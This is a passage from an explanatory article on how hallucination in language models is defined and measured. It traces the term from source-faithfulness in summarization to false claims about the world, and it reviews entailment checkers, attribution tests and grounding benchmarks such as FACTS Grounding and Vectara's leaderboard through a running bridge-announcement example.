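The leading published models do worst on two parts of LLM-AggreFact, ExpertQA (about 60%) and newer summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles (about 67%). Seo and colleagues also discarded or relabeled the most "unsupported" examples in these two parts. In their sample of the news summaries, the number of "unsupported" examples fell from 47 to 21. This matters for interpreting GauntletScore's result because its largest advantage is on the same news summaries, where it scores 76.5% and the next best system scores 70.1%. Its average on the other ten parts would be about 0.8 points below that of nimble-v4-max.

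### Copying scores perfectly

A summarizer can get an excellent entailment score by copying from the article. Maynez and colleagues point out that an article always entails its own first sentence, and they recommend using entailment together with a measure such as ROUGE that compares the summary with a reference text. For the announcement about the bridge, a system that returned "Work begins in May" would get a nearly perfect score without mentioning the council's approval.

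Copying does make summaries more faithful, and *FEQA* had already noted that errors become more frequent as systems reword more. It is hard to tell whether a new system rewords better or simply rewords less. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, found that scores from entailment, FactCC and a third metric all rose with the share of a summary's words that came from the source. They proposed comparing each system with a control that copies equally often.

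To build the controls, they sorted the training examples by how much the human-written summary copied, divided them into four groups and trained the same model, BART, separately on each. People then judged whether the resulting headlines were faithful:

| Control model | Words taken from the source | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the summaries that copied least | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second group | 60.6% | 79.5% |
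| Third group | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Trained on the summaries that copied most | 86.9% | 89.2% |

An ordinary BART model took 76.1% of its words from the source and was faithful 83.3% of the time. Loss Truncation, a method for reducing hallucination, raised the faithful share to 87.2%, but it also raised the share of copied words to 79.6%. A straight line between the two nearest controls gives about 87.8% faithfulness at that level of copying, so the improvement was no greater than copying alone would have produced. The researchers' own method chose the least copied summary that a classifier still labeled faithful. It took 64.6% of its words from the source and was faithful 84.2% of the time, compared with about 81.7% for a control at the same level of copying.

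Some checkers learn to treat copied wording as evidence of support, a weakness they share with older word-overlap metrics. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a small checker by rewarding correct verdicts, and it began to answer "yes" whenever a claim reused phrases from the document.

### Support spread over several sentences

SummaC has the opposite problem with summaries that combine information. "Work on the bridge approved on Tuesday begins in May" is a fair summary of the council's announcement. But the first sentence of the source doesn't mention May, and the second doesn't mention the bridge or Tuesday. Neither sentence alone entails the summary, so the best score is low even though the source as a whole supports all of it. Laban and colleagues tried comparing summary sentences with blocks of two source sentences, but this raised the trained version's balanced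 accuracy only from 74.4% to 74.7%. Two-sentence blocks can't help when the relevant sentences are far apart.

A checker that misses a connection between sentences can also mistake an unsupported claim for a supported one. *MiniCheck* gives the example of an interview about flight delays. The host says that some airlines consider both weather and labor problems beyond their control. The guest replies, "Weather, I understand", but insists that the airlines can deal with their labor problems. A language model's summary stated that experts disagree with the airlines about both. To find the error, a checker has to separate the two issues and connect the guest's reply to the host's remark.

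Training on examples like MiniCheck's helps, but Seo and colleagues found that the larger version of MiniCheck was still well behind the best language model on claims that required several steps of reasoning. Writing out the reasoning can greatly help a small checker. Rao and colleagues trained ThinknCheck, which has one billion parameters, to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict, and it scored 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact. When they trained it to give the verdict alone, it scored 57.5%. Their training examples came from the benchmark's development set, which gave ThinknCheck an advantage over checkers that had never seen such data. On claims that required arithmetic, it was right 52.2% of the time, barely better than guessing.

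### One score for two different faults

An entailment classifier distinguishes contradicted statements from unsupported ones, but most metrics discard the distinction. In the table of invented probabilities, statement (b), about the council's decision, has an entailment score of 0.01, and statement (d), about the cost, has a score of 0.03. A developer who sees only these scores can't tell that the source contradicts (b) but has no information about (d).

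PASCAL's organizers split "no" into two verdicts in 2008, but most checkers have since merged them again. There was little reason to keep the extra verdict if the goal was only to separate faithful summaries from unfaithful ones. When Laban and colleagues added the contradiction probability to their best version of SummaC, its balanced accuracy changed from 74.4% to 74.0%. *MiniCheck* merged the two verdicts because contradictions were rare in its benchmark, and both Rao and colleagues and Seo and colleagues followed it.

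Intrinsic and extrinsic errors are not equally easy to detect, so a metric's overall accuracy depends on how many of each a test contains. *BUMP* (2022), which uses pairs of summaries that differ only by an error in one of them, found that metrics generally do worse on intrinsic errors. Tang and colleagues found that which type is harder to detect depends on the metric and the articles. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, SummaC's simple version caught 82% of the summaries with an extrinsic error in a noun phrase and 66% of those with an intrinsic one. On XSum, QAFactEval caught 55% of the summaries with the extrinsic error and 67% of those with the intrinsic one.

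Some researchers have built tools that also report the type of error. *Interpretable Automatic Fine-grained Inconsistency Detection in Text Summarization* (2023) describes one, but warns that it may label an extrinsic error as intrinsic. *CHI* proposes separate scores for names, relations and quantities, because a summary with three wrong names and one with three wrong numbers can get the same overall score but need different corrections. In the bridge example, an editor can correct (b) from the source alone, but has to find the cost elsewhere to correct (d).

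## How did hallucination come to mean a false claim about the world?

In 2020, Maynez and colleagues treated invented content as a normal part of open-ended generation, which then mostly meant writing stories. Once people began asking language models factual questions, invented content became a fault in open-ended generation too, and researchers applied the existing term "hallucination" to it.

### Chatbots with an encyclopedia

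Researchers who built chatbots and gave them Wikipedia articles to talk about were already using the new meaning. In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) described hallucination as a well-known problem in which language models produce plausible but factually incorrect statements. They cited Maynez and colleagues for this, although that study had defined hallucination by whether an article supports the statement.

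Their opening example had no source text. They asked GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, about Kyunghyun Cho, a machine learning researcher at New York University. The model called him a former Go champion and listed his supposed awards and conference positions. Cho told them which statements were false.

Their own chatbots did have a kind of source. Before each reply, a program searched Wikipedia and passed what it found to the language model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The test conversations came from Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of chats between paid workers in which one of the two could consult Wikipedia. Researchers from the laboratory judged 100 replies from each system, partly on whether some of the reply was "factually incorrect". Without retrieval, 68.2% of replies contained such an error. With retrieval, the rate ranged from 7.9% to 21.5%, depending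 on the system. In the most accurate design, retrieving 25 documents instead of 5 raised the rate from 7.9% to 19.8%.

The judges could see a retrieved passage, but they were asked about the reply's factual accuracy, not whether the passage supported it. In practice, this made less difference than it might seem. One chatbot said the footballer Thierry Henry was the current manager of Monaco. He had left by then, but Shuster and colleagues noted that he still had the job when they obtained their copy of Wikipedia, and they apparently did not treat the reply as a hallucination. The reply resembles (e) in the bridge example, which agrees with the source but is false.

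In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) began with a similar description, "factually invalid statements", but gave their annotators a stricter rule. A reply was a hallucination if the Wikipedia passage did not fully support it, "even if it is true in the real world". Opinions and personal experiences also counted as hallucinations.

They applied this rule to the human-written replies that developers use to train chatbots. Two linguists judged 200 replies from the Wizard of Wikipedia collection and found that 62% were at least partly hallucinated. Paid workers who judged 4,000 replies put the figure at 74.4%. In two similar collections, the linguists found rates of 66.5% and 63.9%.

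In all three collections, more than half of the hallucinations were opinions, feelings or personal experiences, so the people who wrote them were not necessarily getting their facts wrong. In one conversation about Elvis Presley, a worker wrote that a grandfather had heard him sing "Hound Dog" live in Memphis. Under the rule used by Dziri and colleagues, this reply would be a hallucination because no encyclopedia passage supports it, but a judge would have no way to tell whether it was factually incorrect.

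Chatbots trained on such conversations hallucinated even more often. On Wizard of Wikipedia, 81.2% of replies by GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, were at least partly hallucinated. A version designed to stay close to the passage reduced this to 36%, but another 42% of its replies were supported by the passage but unhelpful, mostly because they copied it while ignoring the conversation.

The two studies measured hallucination in the same conversations, but their rates are not comparable because they defined it differently. A chatbot that received the council's announcement and added the correct cost of the bridge, as in (c), would pass Shuster and colleagues' test but fail the other study's. Ji and colleagues observed that researchers tolerated hallucination more in dialogue than in summarization, because a chatbot also has to be engaging.

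### The laboratories' definitions

Facebook AI Research's *Blender Bot 2.0* (2021), which announced a chatbot that could search the internet, used "hallucination" to mean confident but false statements. This definition does not mention a source. Engadget's article on the release, *Facebook's BlenderBot chat AI*, reported that the previous version had a strong tendency to hallucinate because it knew little about current events. So the word had reached the technology press before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

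OpenAI at first kept closer to the older meaning. Its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a family of models that preceded ChatGPT, gave hallucination rates for *closed-domain* tasks, in which the answer must come only from the supplied text. InstructGPT made up information not in the input 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. OpenAI used a separate set of questions, TruthfulQA, to test whether the models repeated falsehoods about the world.

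OpenAI's report on GPT-4 in March 2023 applied the word to both faults. A closed-domain hallucination adds information that is not in the text the model was told to rely on. An open-domain hallucination is false information about the world, stated confidently and without reference to any particular text. Adding the bridge's correct cost to a summary of the announcement is a closed-domain hallucination, but the same figure is the right answer if the user simply asked what the bridge costs.

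The public learned only the second meaning, a false claim about the world. Cambridge Dictionary chose "hallucinate" as its word of the year for 2023 and added a new sense of the word, for when an artificial intelligence produces false information.

### Surveys that covered both faults

Researchers now had one word for two faults, and in 2023 two widely cited surveys tried to sort them out. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, argued that the meaning had expanded because language models can do so many different tasks. They distinguished three types, which the version they published in 2025 illustrates with these examples:

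- *Input-conflicting*: the output departs from what the user supplied. A user asks for a summary of a text about a friend named Hill, and the model calls him Lucas.
- *Context-conflicting*: the output contradicts something the model wrote earlier. An answer about the commissioner of the National Basketball Association begins with Adam Silver and later calls him Stern, the name of his predecessor.
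- *Fact-conflicting*: the output contradicts established knowledge. The model names the wrong woman as the mother of King Afonso II of Portugal.

The 2025 version also puts every statement that nobody can verify into the third type, "fact-conflicting", even though such a statement need not conflict with any fact. Zhang and colleagues do this to have a clear standard, but acknowledge that it is disputed. Their example is an idea for a research paper, which may be sensible although no reference work confirms it.

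They also found that research on language models concentrated on the third type. They suggest this is partly because it is harder to study, since no single source can serve as the reference for everything a chat assistant might be asked. Each evaluator therefore has to choose which sources to treat as "established world knowledge."

In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) divided hallucinations into two types. They reasoned that the old categories needed adjusting because chat assistants are open-ended and their hallucinations are mostly factual errors. One of the two types, *factuality hallucination*, includes contradictions, such as crediting Thomas Edison with the telephone, and fabrications, such as claiming that a "Parisian tiger" died out when the Eiffel Tower was built.

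Their *faithfulness hallucinations* include much more than statements that a source does not support. If a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model answers that it is Paris, they count the answer as a hallucination because the model did not follow the instruction. They also count a solution that correctly reaches 2*x* = 8 and then concludes that *x* = 3. If failures to follow instructions and arithmetic errors both count, it is hard to think of a mistake that would not be a hallucination.

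Two similar terms can also mislead readers of the earlier literature. In summarization, a "factual hallucination" was a true statement that the article being summarized did not support, whereas in the survey by Huang and colleagues, a "factuality hallucination" is a false or unverifiable statement.

Later surveys disagree about what counts as a hallucination. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still divides hallucinations into factuality and faithfulness types, while *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024) treats hallucination and factuality as separate problems. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) counts a statement as a factual hallucination if no training text supports it, even when the statement is correct. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from the many overlapping schemes that researchers are still working out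 how to categorize hallucinations.

### An audit of 103 papers

In *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP* (2024), Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues examined how researchers used the word. They searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, for papers up to April 2024 and kept the 103 that were mainly about hallucination. The largest group, with 38 papers, was about conversational systems. Another 16 were about summarization, 14 about generating reports from data, 12 about translation and 8 about captioning.

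Only 44 of the 103 papers defined hallucination, and only 29 followed an existing framework. The auditors counted 31 different frameworks, but they treated each combination of attributes, such as "fluent", "confident" or "nonfactual", as a separate framework, so some may differ only slightly. More worryingly, 87 papers tried to measure hallucination, so at least 43 did so without defining it. About a third of those that measured it relied on statistical scores, which include BLEU and ROUGE.

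The auditors also found that papers on summarization mostly defined hallucination by intrinsic and extrinsic errors, while those on conversational systems added factual errors and fluency. A statement such as "our method reduces hallucination by 40%" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition and test the researchers used.

### Should hallucination and factuality be separate?

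Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, wanted to reverse part of the expansion. Several of them had also worked on the 2022 survey by Ji and colleagues, and they argued that the surveys of 2023 had confused two problems. In their view, an output is a hallucination if it is inconsistent with what the model had access to, either in its input or in its training data. Whether the output is true is a question of factuality. They illustrate the difference with the Summer Olympics:

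- A model whose training data ends in September 2023 says, in late 2024, that the latest Games were in Tokyo. This is false, since Paris had hosted them that summer, but it is not a hallucination because it agrees with the training data.
- A model says that the latest Games were in Cape Town, which has never hosted them. This is an *extrinsic* hallucination, because the training data does not support it.
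- A document states that the 2024 Games took place on Mars. A user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model says Paris. This is true, but it is an *intrinsic* hallucination because it contradicts the input.

Engadget reported a real error like the Tokyo answer, in which the original BlenderBot kept generating the claim that the American football player Tom Brady played for the New England Patriots, a team he had left in 2020. If the cause was outdated training data, Bang and colleagues would call this a factuality problem.

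They separate hallucination from factuality for two main reasons. First, judging factuality requires an authority outside the model, and people may disagree about which one to trust. Judging hallucination in their sense requires only a comparison with material the model has already received. Second, the remedies differ. A model can avoid a hallucination by declining to answer when it is unsure, but this gives it no new information. Looking up recent documents can correct an outdated answer.

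Some later results support a distinction between types of hallucination, although not exactly this one. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) tested ways of detecting hallucinations from a model's uncertainty. Methods that generate several answers and measure how much they disagree worked well for extrinsic hallucinations but generally failed for intrinsic ones, for which measuring the model's attention to its input was more useful. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 measures of uncertainty and found that their relationship with hallucination was often weak and varied with the task and the model. Both studies suggest that evaluators should test answers based on a document separately from answers given from memory, but neither shows that an outdated answer needs a different name from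 an invented one.

The separation does little to help someone who books a hotel because of an outdated answer, even if the training data once supported that answer. Bang and colleagues also don't count a statement as a hallucination if some part of the training data supports it, even if the statement is controversial. By their definition, a model that repeats a popular myth from the web is not hallucinating. They don't consider such answers acceptable, but they want other tests to catch them.

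A more serious difficulty is that outsiders can rarely inspect the training data. Most leading developers do not publish it, and it is far too large to read. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a substitute, assuming that most advanced models have been trained on it. In their test of short answers, one language model writes 5,000 new questions from Wikipedia pages, and another checks whether the tested model's answers match the expected ones. GPT-4o declined to answer 4.1% of the questions and got 45.2% of the rest wrong. The largest Llama 3.1 model declined 56.8% and got 26.8% of the rest wrong. Both models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them.

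In practice, this is a factuality test limited to facts that were probably in the model's training data. It can also depart from the definition. If Wikipedia gives one date for a battle and a history book in the training data gives another, the test accepts only Wikipedia's date, even though the definition permits either. For longer answers, the evaluators check each statement against Wikipedia and deliberately don't search the rest of the internet, so a true statement that the model learned from a newspaper can count as unsupported. A further task, which asks about invented animals and shops, largely avoids the problem because no training data should mention them. Agnimo and colleagues describe the standard more carefully, as knowledge that a model "is expected to have encountered" during training.

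### Six definitions and the same six outputs

A few months after *HalluLens*, researchers mostly from OpenAI chose a simpler definition. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls hallucinations "plausible falsehoods". In its first example, the researchers asked an open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date each time.

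They mention the rival definition based on training data and argue that their mathematical results apply to it too. Their argument depends on the training data containing no errors, because a false statement then can't have any support in it. Real training data contains errors and outdated facts, so the two definitions can lead to different conclusions, as they do for the Tokyo answer.

To compare these definitions, suppose again that a system has to summarize the council's bridge announcement, which wrongly gives May as the starting month.

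| Definition | What serves as the source | Outputs that count as hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues, 2020 | The article | (b), (c), (d), (f) |
| Ji and colleagues, 2022 | Whatever the task supplies, such as a document, a table or the conversation so far; for question answering, world knowledge | (b), (c), (d), (f) |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | The user's input, the model's own earlier text, and established world knowledge | (b), (d), (e), (f) and probably (c) |
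| Huang and colleagues, 2023 | The user's instructions and documents, the output's own logic, and real-world facts | (b), (d), (e), (f); (c) is unclear |
| Bang and colleagues, 2025 | The input and the training data | (b), (c), (d), (f) |
| Kalai and colleagues, 2025 | None is needed, because the test is whether the output is true | (b), (d), (e) |

All six classify (b), the rejection, and (d), the wrong cost, as hallucinations, but not (a), the council's approval. They differ on the other three outputs, which are the same three on which faithfulness and factuality differ.

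Output (e), "Work begins in May", shows the change in meaning most clearly. It is faithful by the standard of Maynez and colleagues, but a hallucination when checked against the world. Under the definitions in the two 2023 surveys, an output must be consistent with both the source and the world, so (e) and (f) both fail. A system summarizing this announcement therefore cannot say when work begins without hallucinating, unless it points out that the announcement is wrong.

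Two entries need interpretation. Zhang and colleagues gave a model several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple his mentor had returned to in Japan. The model named one, although the paragraphs did not. Zhang and colleagues called this a clear case of input-conflicting hallucination without saying whether the answer was true, so (c) should count too. For Kalai and colleagues, the difficult case is (f), "Work begins in June". It is not a falsehood, but it contradicts the user's prompt, and they describe intrinsic hallucinations as outputs that do this. Their example doesn't settle the question, because it concerns models that miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", and those answers both contradicted the prompt and were false.

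When there is a source, Bang and colleagues count the same outputs as hallucinations that Maynez and colleagues did in 2020. Their definition differs most when there is no source. Suppose a resident asks a chat assistant when work on the bridge begins, without supplying the announcement, and the assistant's training data includes only the erroneous version, which says May. Bang and colleagues would not call the false answer "May" a hallucination, because it matches the training data, but they would call the true answer "June" one. Kalai and colleagues would count only "May" as a hallucination, because it is false.

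### The changing meaning of "extrinsic"

The word "extrinsic" has stayed in use throughout these changes, but its meaning has shifted. Maynez and colleagues used it for a hallucination that added information a reader could not infer from the article. Ji and colleagues made the term more precise by requiring that the source neither support nor contradict the output. Huang and colleagues, when describing the older categories, wrote that nobody could verify such an output from the source "or external knowledge bases". That addition excludes (c), since a public record of building costs could confirm it.

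Bang and colleagues use "extrinsic" to mean inconsistent with the training data. They also widened "intrinsic" to include details that the input does not support. Under this wording, the cost in (c) is intrinsic because it is correct but not mentioned in the input. Maynez and colleagues would have called it extrinsic. Kalai and colleagues describe extrinsic hallucinations as ones that contradict the training data or external reality.

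The label for a wrong answer to a factual question has changed in the opposite direction. When researchers on question answering treated world knowledge as the source, they called an answer that contradicted it an intrinsic hallucination. Since 2025, the same answer has usually been called extrinsic.

Citations have hidden some of these changes. Hajji and colleagues credit the survey by Ji and colleagues with defining extrinsic hallucinations as outputs that the training data does not support. The survey does not contain that definition, and one of its examples contradicts it. In that example, a model hallucinates when it reproduces someone's email address from its training data, because the address was not in the input. Under the newer definition, the address would not be an extrinsic hallucination, because the training data contains it. Even Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, who studied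 the lack of agreed definitions, cite the survey as describing hallucinations as unsupported by the training data.

Rates of extrinsic hallucination from different years may therefore measure different things. The 2020 study of BBC articles measured how often a summary added unsupported information, while *HalluLens* uses short answers to measure how often a model is wrong when it answers from memory.

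### One framework for every task

Liu and colleagues, who proposed their unified definition in 2025 and revised it in June 2026, do not try to choose among these meanings. They argue that each is a special case of one definition, and that researchers disagree because they leave part of it unstated. An evaluator should specify three things:

- the *reference world*, which determines what counts as true and can be a document, a database, a dated copy of Wikipedia or the position on a chessboard
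- the *view*, which is the part of that world the system can see when it answers
- the *conflict policy*, which determines what takes priority when sources of information disagree

The evaluator then splits the output into atomic claims, short statements of one fact each, and labels each one true, false or unknown according to the reference world and the conflict policy.

*an output is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false*

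In one of their examples, a system summarizes an article about a company whose revenue fell short of analysts' expectations, but writes that revenue exceeded them. The reference world is the article, which the system can see in full. In another, a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model names Haruki Murakami instead of Jon Fosse. The reference world is now the official record of winners, which the model cannot see, so it has to answer from memory.

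The framework also applies to agents, which are systems that take actions such as clicking buttons on a web page. For example, a user tells an agent to press "Submit" on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent says it will click the Submit button, which falsely implies that the button exists. If the agent had described the page correctly and then pressed "Cancel", Liu and colleagues would call that a planning error. They therefore use "hallucination" more narrowly than Huang and colleagues, who include some failures to follow instructions.

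Stating the three parts helps explain results that otherwise look contradictory. Retrieval enlarges the view, so it should help most when the reference world consists of written facts, and less when the system has to track a changing web page. A model can also become more faithful in its summaries and less accurate in its answers, because the two tests use different reference worlds. In a game such as chess, a program has access to the whole reference world, so it can label claims without human annotators. Liu and colleagues built the HalluWorld benchmark on this principle.

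The definition may not cover the earlier ones, and (c) is a good test. If the reference world is the council's announcement, the true cost in (c) and the false cost in (d) are both unknown, so neither is a hallucination, although Maynez and colleagues count both. If the announcements never mentioned costs, a summarizer could add an invented cost to every summary and still have a hallucination rate of zero. Such cases are not rare, since extrinsic hallucinations were by far the more common kind in the BBC study.

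Changing the reference world does not solve the problem. If it is the real world, (d) becomes false, as it should, but (c) becomes true and (e) becomes a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues use this definition. Another option is to treat everything missing from the source as false. Liu and colleagues come close to this when they describe the article about the company as "complete and authoritative". CHAIR does this for objects in photographs, but for the bridge the rule would make every possible cost false, including the actual one.

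A better solution is to change the claim. A summary describes a document's contents, so (c) can be read as claiming that, according to the announcement, the bridge costs 4 million. That claim is false, and so is the corresponding one for (d). This agrees with the verdicts of Maynez and colleagues and requires no odd assumptions about the bridge. The framework of Liu and colleagues allows this change because it leaves the choice of claims to whoever designs the evaluation. But an evaluator could then specify the reference world, the view and the conflict policy in full and still get either answer for (c), depending on how they word the claim.

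Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can write down every fact about the world, so for questions without a source they recommend a limited, fixed reference, such as a particular copy of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. They accept that the evaluation then measures agreement with that reference rather than truth. Evaluators of chat assistants are again comparing one text with another, as summarization researchers did in 2020, but the assistant may never have seen the reference.

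## Do the source-based measures still work when an assistant is given documents?

A chat assistant often has a source, such as a report the user pastes in, web pages from a search engine, or an error message from a program it runs. An evaluator can compare the answer with this text, much as summarization researchers did in 2020. Their measures still work well here, though researchers now often say "attribution" or "grounding" instead of "faithfulness."

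### According to the announcement

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes one definition of support meant to work for summaries, conversations and reports generated from tables. It defines a statement *s* as attributable if the system supplies a passage *P* with it and an ordinary reader would agree that "According to *P*, *s*".

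In the bridge example, this gives the same results as the older definition of faithfulness. Statement (e) is false but passes because, according to the announcement, work begins in May. The correct cost in (c) fails because the announcement doesn't mention it. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoided judging whether statements are true, and left evaluators to measure the quality of the source separately.

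Their main addition was a way to handle sentences that depend on a conversation. In their example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album, "Wonderwall Music", and then how old he was when it came out. The system replies, "he was 25 years old". An annotator can't check that sentence alone because it doesn't say who "he" is, so they have to judge what it means in context, which is that George Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" was released. A Wikipedia paragraph that gives his date of birth (February 1943) and the release date (November 1968) supports this, although the reader has to subtract one from the other.

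The annotation has two steps:

1. Annotators see the output and any earlier conversation, but not the source. They say whether they can understand all the information in it.
2. If they can, they see the source and judge whether it supports all of that information. Misleading wording, missing context or a slightly changed detail is enough to fail the output.

The researchers hid the source in step 1 because annotators who had already seen it might use it to interpret a vague sentence without noticing that the sentence was vague.

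Five annotators judged each example by majority vote. The table gives the share of understandable outputs that the source fully supported, for the best system on each task and for the human reference texts.

| Task | Best system | Human reference texts |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions in a conversation (QReCC) | 87.9% | 87.8% |
| Chatting about a topic (Wizard of Wikipedia) | 92.4% | 15.6% |
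| Summarizing news (CNN and the Daily Mail) | 99.4% | 54.1% |
| Describing part of a table (ToTTo) | 88.6% | 91.0% |

The human texts did badly on two of the tasks because people add things they know, and the annotators compared each chat reply with a single Wikipedia sentence. The best summarizer got its 99.4% by copying from the article.

The test detects whether a system uses its source. On QReCC, when a model never saw the document, only 15% of its answers were both understandable and supported by it.

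Annotators agreed fairly well on whether a document supported a reply, at 0.69 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the researchers also judged a small sample and were stricter. In one case, a reply described a charity founded by John Mayer, but the document said only "Mayer". The annotators accepted the reply, while the researchers objected that the document might be about someone else.

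### Conflicting and baseless information

RAGTruth (2024) is a collection of answers that six language models wrote when summarizing texts, answering questions about passages and turning data into prose. Human annotators marked every span that conflicted with the supplied material or had no basis in it. Agnimo and colleagues note that a true statement can still count as a hallucination here if the material does not support it.

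The two labels keep the division between intrinsic and extrinsic errors but are easier to apply. It was unclear whether (f), "Work begins in June", was intrinsic, because "June" does not appear in the announcement. But (f) clearly conflicts with the announcement, as does (b), the council's rejection. The two costs, (c) and (d), are baseless.

In their experiments, Agnimo and colleagues merged the labels and counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained at least one marked span. They had to use the original answers because new ones would have had no annotations. RAGTruth's annotations are therefore useful for testing programs that detect hallucinations, but not for measuring how often a newer assistant hallucinates.

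Detecting hallucinations remains difficult when the source is long. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) introduced TRIVIA+, a human-annotated collection with longer source texts than any earlier one of its kind. Popular detectors still had much room for improvement on such collections, and asking a language model to judge was competitive with more elaborate methods.

### An answer has to be useful as well as supported

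A system can avoid unsupported statements by saying very little, just as a summarizer can avoid them by copying. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) therefore checks both that an answer adequately addresses the user's request and that the supplied document supports every claim in the answer that needs support.

The benchmark has 1,719 examples from fields such as medicine, law and finance. Each combines a document of up to about 20,000 words, a request that calls for a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. One request is to summarize why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The answer "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is faithful, but it fails because it gives no reasons.

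Google DeepMind describes the usefulness check as coming first. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version in which the judges assess support first and then disqualify unhelpful answers. The order doesn't affect the score, since an answer has to pass both checks.

The top score in December 2024 was 83.6%, by an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. A year later it was 74.2%, by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The examples were the same, but the second version replaced the first version's three judge models with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and changed the judges' instructions, so the lower score doesn't mean that models had become less faithful. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest.

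The new judges agreed with people better than the old ones did, but they still made many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 answers, about 79% of which people had accepted as grounded. The published error rates imply the following:

| Judge | Ungrounded answers caught | Grounded answers wrongly rejected | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% | 27% | 64% |
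| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 17% | 77% |

The two judges' average grounding score for this set of answers would be about 70%, although people accepted 79%. The judges therefore probably account for some of the gap between the leading models and 100%. The benchmark is more useful for comparing models that differ widely than for estimating how often an assistant departs from a document.

### Vectara's harder test

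Since 2023, Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection, has ranked language models by how faithfully they summarize. Each model on its leaderboard receives an article and an instruction to use only the information in it. Vectara's own detector, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. A model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5.

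By late 2025 the leading models had such similar scores that the ranking no longer separated them well. Vectara replaced the 1,000 original articles with more than 7,700, some up to 32,000 tokens long. About half are complex, such as a manual explaining how a chip's pins determine the way a device starts. The leading models had higher hallucination rates on the new articles, as Vectara had expected, though rates from the two versions are not comparable. Rates were also higher for complex articles and generally for longer ones.

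At the launch of the new version, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. The newer and generally much stronger Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. These models reason at length before answering. Their rates may be higher because they draw more conclusions of their own, which the instructions forbid ("Do not infer"). The subtraction that gives George Harrison's age would break this rule, although it passes the test by Rashkin and colleagues.

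The low rates also need some caution because Vectara does not check whether a summary is useful. "The council made a decision about a bridge" would be a poor summary of the announcement, but it would not count as a hallucination. Vectara reports the average length of each model's summaries, which helps identify models that write very little. It also reports how often a model declines to summarize, since refusals do not count toward the hallucination rate.

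The detector is another source of uncertainty. According to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), trained detectors such as HHEM struggle on FaithBench, a difficult set of human-annotated summaries by ten language models. FaithJudge instead shows a language model a few annotated summaries of the same article before asking it to judge a new one. Its verdicts agreed with human ones much more often, but people must first annotate some summaries of every article.

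### Retrieved pages and citations

When an assistant puts a link after a sentence, it implies that the linked page supports the sentence. Attribution is the natural test of whether it does. If the assistant gives the correct cost, as in (c), and links to the council's announcement, the citation is wrong even though the answer is true, because the announcement contains nothing about money. A link to the same page after (e), "Work begins in May", would be an accurate citation for a false answer. An accurate citation makes an answer easier to check, whether or not the answer is true.

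Citing is harder for an assistant with a search engine than in the conversational tasks that Rashkin and colleagues studied. In those tasks, the systems that used evidence received a relevant passage in advance, whereas the assistant has to find suitable pages and match each one to the right sentence. It can give a correct answer and cite the wrong page for it.

Cheng and colleagues test search separately from grounding. The search questions require several steps, such as finding the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse, and every model uses the same search engine. A judge compares the final answer with the expected one but doesn't check citations, so a correct answer passes even if none of the retrieved pages supports it. The researchers removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, which makes it less likely that models answer from memory.

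The results show how much the choice of test matters. These are scores from December 2025, in percent:

| Model | Answers based on a document | Answers found by searching | Answers from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.9 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 77.7 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 83.8 | 76.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 73.2 | 30.6 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 75.3 | 58.6 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 74.8 | 57.1 |

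OpenAI's o3 was nearly as good as GPT-5 at finding answers, but only about half as likely to pass the document-based test. Gemini 3 Pro did much better than its predecessor in the last two columns and worse in the first. Part of the difference comes from length, since a single unsupported claim fails a long answer, while a short answer contains little besides the fact in question. Even so, a model's score for true answers is a poor guide to whether it will say only what a document supports.

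### When the document is wrong

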